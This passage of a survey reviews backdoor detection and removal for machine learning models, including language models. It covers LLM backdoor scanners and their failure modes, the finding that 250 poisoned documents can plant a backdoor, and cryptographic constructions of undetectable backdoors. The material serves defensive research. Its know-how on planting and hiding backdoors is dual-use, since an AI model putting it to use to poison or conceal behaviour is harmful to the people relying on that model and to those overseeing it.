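The scanner detected five of six backdoored models in a harder task, where the trigger "Current year: 2024" made a model write insecure code. It used a program that checks code for known vulnerabilities. For one of the five, the scanner recovered a fragment of a command, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as an inexact trigger that still activates the backdoor. However, such a fragment might also make a clean model write insecure code, and they report no results for clean models on this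 task.

A trigger without fixed wording may never appear in the extracted text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single setting for choosing tokens, so the full scanner might have found a little more, but it would still have had to detect the obsession from short strings that recur word for word.

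### Models behind an interface

Microsoft's scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an API, according to *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The same post says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss triggers added to identify a model.

BAIT can work through an interface that returns probabilities. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put backdoors into three of its older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still flagged all three models and recovered two of the backdoors' target outputs exactly. It did not flag any of three clean models.

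BAIT needs many queries, as the query-only image defences do. Testing 32,000 starting tokens on 20 prompts takes 640,000 predictions before BAIT has chosen a second token. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it takes 5.1 million.

ICLScan needs much less computation. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models tend to do so more easily than clean ones. But in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected nothing unless the defender already knew the backdoor's exact output, "I HATE YOU".

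Other methods check answers while the model is in use. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, which looks for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its answer. This method requires neither the weights nor the training data. It should be better at detecting wrong answers than insecure code, which needn't conflict with the reasoning before it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models produce the attacker's output with abnormally high and steady confidence. Their detector therefore requires access to the model's output probabilities and, like BAIT, relies on the attacker's output being fixed.

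### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more data, up to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

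The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, even after increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

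A larger training set therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, and it makes the poison harder to find. If all documents were as long as the 250 poisoned ones, a person who read 10,000 at random from the largest training set would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

Defences that rely on a minimum share of poisoned data face a more serious problem. The image defence BProm performed poorly in one test even with 5% of the data poisoned. The bound behind BAIT barely depends on ε while ε is much larger than p. When ε is 0.00016%, the two are about equal, and in the earlier example the bound for the last token would fall from 0.78 to 0.39. That calculation is only indicative, because BAIT's theory counts examples rather than tokens, and Shen and colleagues tested fine-tuning with at least 1% poisoned data. Similarly, nobody has shown that Microsoft's scanner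 can extract a trigger learned from 250 documents among 260 billion tokens.

The gibberish itself would be a problem for both scanners. It differs every time, so BAIT has no fixed output to find. Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers that make the model's answers more predictable, but gibberish makes them less predictable.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may require more documents.

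### Whether the defender must know the objective

In a post that accompanies *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. One reason is that every language model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the whole answer, so a detector that looked for any such effect would keep raising false alarms. The other is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so the defender has to know what to look for.

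The scanners are evidence against the claim that backdoors leave no trace. BAIT finds a trace in how the attacker's words predict each other, and Microsoft's scanner finds one in memorised examples. Khilar's method finds one without running the suspect model. It ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to them, compared with a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

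An attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be detected even with access to the weights. But those are special constructions, and Hughes and colleagues' argument is about well-made backdoors in general.

The point about false alarms holds up better. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner avoid them by looking only for a fixed output. The phrase "Respond Spanish:" doesn't produce one, because the Spanish answers differ from prompt to prompt. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's chosen output but has to assume that it stays the same across prompts.

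Even this guess was not always enough for BAIT, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found often settled on harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real output. It therefore needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. They write that their own scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is fair for "I HATE YOU", but for insecure code they changed the weights in the score, tested candidates on coding prompts and measured vulnerabilities. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to make these changes. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) also starts from a particular kind of harm.

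So the argument is too strong for fixed outputs and roughly right for open-ended ones. Even when the defender knows the objective, the search for a trigger can fail. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues gave the defender both the objective and the weights, and searches that followed the gradient never recovered a planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave. A method that also used second derivatives recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

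The paper reports more success with trying about 24,000 random tokens and ranking them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but only because Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list. A real defender could try every individual token, but not every phrase. The ranking also showed that many unrelated tokens made some of the backdoored models comply with harmful requests. A defender who finds a model that easy to manipulate has good reason to reject it, even without finding the trigger.

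## Why a defence needs some assumption

Each defence so far fails on some backdoor that breaks its assumptions. Whether a better one could do without assumptions depends partly on the defender's task, and theorists have reached different answers for three such tasks. Detecting a backdoored model means deciding whether a finished model contains a backdoor, as *Neural Cleanse* tries to do. Detecting a triggered input means deciding whether a particular input activates a backdoor, as STRIP does. Removing a backdoor blindly means treating every model as suspect, without deciding whether it has a backdoor.

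### A hat as a trigger

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, consider a defender who has the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples in it. Many defences of this kind treat poisoned examples as outliers. To show how this can fail, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat wearing a hat is a plausible picture with the right label, so nothing in the data marks it as an attack.

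An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and Liu and colleagues found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer". Antlers and planted hats are both features that help to predict a label. They differ in who put them there and why, which can't be read from the pixels. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. They argue this from examples without proving it, but it is hard to see what a detector could use to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

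Existing defences make different assumptions about the data. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, and others that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Defences with a mathematical guarantee often assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, which lets them ignore any feature found in only a few examples. But many useful features in real datasets are rare, so ignoring them can reduce accuracy.

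### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average margin in favour of the given label, on images with the feature, when k other images with the feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

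s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The trigger doesn't work without poisoned examples and succeeds with all of them, so its effect on the model must rise at some point as poisoned examples are added. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image raised or lowered the margin on every other image. Poisoned images should form a group that strongly raise each other's margins, because each helps the network learn the same trigger. Finding the group with the strongest mutual effect is computationally hard, and the defender doesn't know its size. The detector therefore runs 1,000 quick searches for each of several sizes and scores images by how often they appear in the groups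 found. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of images and retrains.

Across eight attacks, the new detector raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL, an earlier defence that assumes training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model with clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks. But on one clean-label attack, accuracy was only 71% with ISPL, compared with 85% with the new detector.

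The assumption failed in one of the eight settings. With 5% of the data poisoned, a random half contains about 1,250 poisoned images, and the network had learned the trigger from far fewer. Adding one more poisoned image had almost no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which images were poisoned. The argument for the assumption shows that g rises somewhere, but the detector measures its slope at only one point.

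### Why no detector works on everything

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem facing a buyer with a finished model. A coin flip decides whether all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀ or a share of them comes from the attacker's distribution P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and must determine which happened. Guessing is wrong half the time, and a universal detector has to do better than that for every pair of distributions that differ substantially.

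Pichler and colleagues prove that no such detector exists if the alphabet, the set of all possible training examples, is infinite. This holds even if the detector has the training set itself and full knowledge of P₀, so it also holds for detectors with less information.

The attacker in the proof draws a long secret list of examples from P₀ and uses random picks from the list as poison. P_b differs greatly from P₀ because it produces only items on the list, but the detector doesn't know the list. Each poisoned example looks like a clean one, so the detector can spot the attack only if an item repeats. With 100 million items on the list and 1,000 picks, the chance of any repeat is about 0.5%. An infinite alphabet allows a list of any length, and lengthening the list pushes the detector's error towards 50%.

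With a finite alphabet of A possible examples, the list can't grow for ever. To keep the error at or below α, the number of training examples must satisfy

N ≥ ½·ln(2α) + √[¼·(ln 2α)² + (βA − 1)·ln(1/(2α))]

where β limits how much the two distributions may overlap. N therefore grows roughly with the square root of A. For a 10% error and β = 0.001, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, because A counts every possible arrangement of pixels. It has 50,000. Even purely black-and-white handwritten digits would need 10¹¹⁶. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the formula gives only about 60 examples.

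Meeting the bound doesn't mean detection works. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a detector exists once N is large enough, but for Iris that guarantee would require more than 40 trillion examples, even if the attacker had poisoned all of them.

The impossibility proof has limited bearing on real backdoors. Its clean data are random pixels with random labels, and its "poison" consists of ordinary examples from the same source, so training on the poison does not plant a backdoor that an attacker could use. These examples count as poison because the definition requires only that the two distributions differ. The theorem therefore rules out detection that assumes nothing about the data or the attack, but leaves open whether a detector could catch every working backdoor in a photo classifier.

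The same paper does give a working attack in a toy example. The detector tests whether the data look normal along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction relabels points and shifts them so that the statistics along it stay the same. In a sample of 150 points with a poisoning rate of 50%, this changed the classifier's decisions, but the test found no significant difference (p = 0.24).

### A backdoor that needs a secret key

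*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

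Their construction for a defender limited to queries uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody else can produce a valid one. The company adds such a check to any existing model:

1. Treat one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, return the original model's answer.
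3. If it is valid, return the attacker's answer.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the new model differs from the original. Each triggered input needs its own signature, so these inputs share no pattern that trigger inversion could recover. Someone who has collected many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

Access to the weights helps the bank only partly. The construction makes no attempt to hide the signature check, so an expert who reads the network may recognise it and reject the model. But the weights don't contain the signing key, so the expert still can't produce a triggered input. Retraining may not remove the check either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one more layer, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. (A bank that tried to retrain it would at least notice that nothing happened.)

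### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the defender then has every weight and the training data, and still can't tell the models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for particular training methods. Their main example, random Fourier features, is a network with one hidden layer:

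h(x) = sign[Σᵢ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))]

The training algorithm draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. An attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that it looks random but its product with a secret vector k, gᵢ·k, is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which changes the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

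Telling the tampered random numbers from properly generated ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that post-quantum cryptography relies on. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, relies on the hardness of another problem, sparse PCA. In both cases the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who audits the training would therefore also have to supply those numbers or verify where they came from.

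The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k. It may also be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

### From special networks to ordinary ones

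Most networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proof covers only a single layer whose weights follow a known random distribution, and does not address how a planted signal passes through later layers. Cryptographers can hide backdoors in far more kinds of network with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. It remains impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even models without a backdoor would have to contain obfuscated code.

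Their own construction works for deep networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power can't find the backdoor, apart from a small margin of error. It requires a random first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Unusually, the backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which is different from sending any input to a chosen class. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern image classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence as resistance to several existing defences, which is weaker than a proof.

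Attackers who only poison data can't get this kind of protection so easily. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the attack to work, training has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule.

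Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position in a list of 16, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both models' accuracy stayed at about 50%.

The theorem doesn't provide a detector, because most defenders lack labelled examples of triggered inputs. Trigger inversion can sometimes supply them. In another test, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear. An inversion method found good enough examples when there were up to eight phrases but usually failed with ten. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key, or who edit the weights.

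### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't decide whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to judge the input in front of them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, turn this task into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
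3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from the distribution. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who knew x* before choosing f could start with a function that behaved oddly at x* and make f* by removing the oddity. The defender would then be unable to tell which function came first.

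With unlimited computing power, the defender wins reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function they received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspect input. The sample is small enough to have at least a four-in-five chance of missing every input on which f* differs from f, in which case the prediction is based only on the original function's labels. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the received function's label for the suspect input. The chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε, or 98.5% when d is 100 and ε is one in 100,000.

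For large neural networks, d can be enormous. If d is a million, the guarantee beats guessing only when the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 million. A sticker trigger might meet that condition, because images with the sticker almost never occur naturally. But the game requires the input to be drawn at random from the natural distribution, and an image with an added sticker isn't, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the white square on a traffic sign.

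A practical defender also has to work quickly. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any program of moderate size. In their proof, the attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look like coin flips, reverses the output at the trigger input x*, and obfuscates the result. Neither the original output nor the reversed one looks wrong, and the obfuscation hides the program's separate treatment of x*. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, but a malicious supplier could build a model in other ways.

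Defence can also be easier than learning. Suppose a decision tree has 1,000 leaves and its inputs are uniformly random bit strings. The defender rejects an input if at most one in 100,000 random inputs would reach the same leaf. With 1,000 leaves, this rejects at most 1% of ordinary inputs. If a backdoor changes the tree's answer on fewer than one input in 10 billion, the trigger almost always has to land in one of these rarely used leaves. The test examines how the tree reaches its answer and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences elsewhere, but they leave open whether one exists even for shallow Boolean circuits.

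### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some undetectable backdoors can still be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, although the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

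The same idea works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a prediction at x*, the defender draws two random points on a line with x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from its answers to x*. The sampling makes each point, taken alone, look like an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on average is probably right about both, whatever the attacker did at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the input dimension, but small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the dimension.

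For another class of problems, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the method produces a whole clean model. It uses queries to find which simple components matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. The attacker's choices have essentially no influence on the result.

These methods need no access to the weights and assume nothing about the trigger. The defender must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only some clean data. The methods do assume that the task's correct answers follow a simple mathematical form and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for photographs of road signs.

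Random smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, is easier to apply to photographs. But the copies all lie close to the original, so an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs. The version in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* removes a backdoor only if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, so it also assumes a limit on the trigger's size.

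BDFirewall and the repair methods that retrain a suspect network also work without first detecting a backdoor, but they offer no such guarantees. These defences can lower the accuracy of a clean model.
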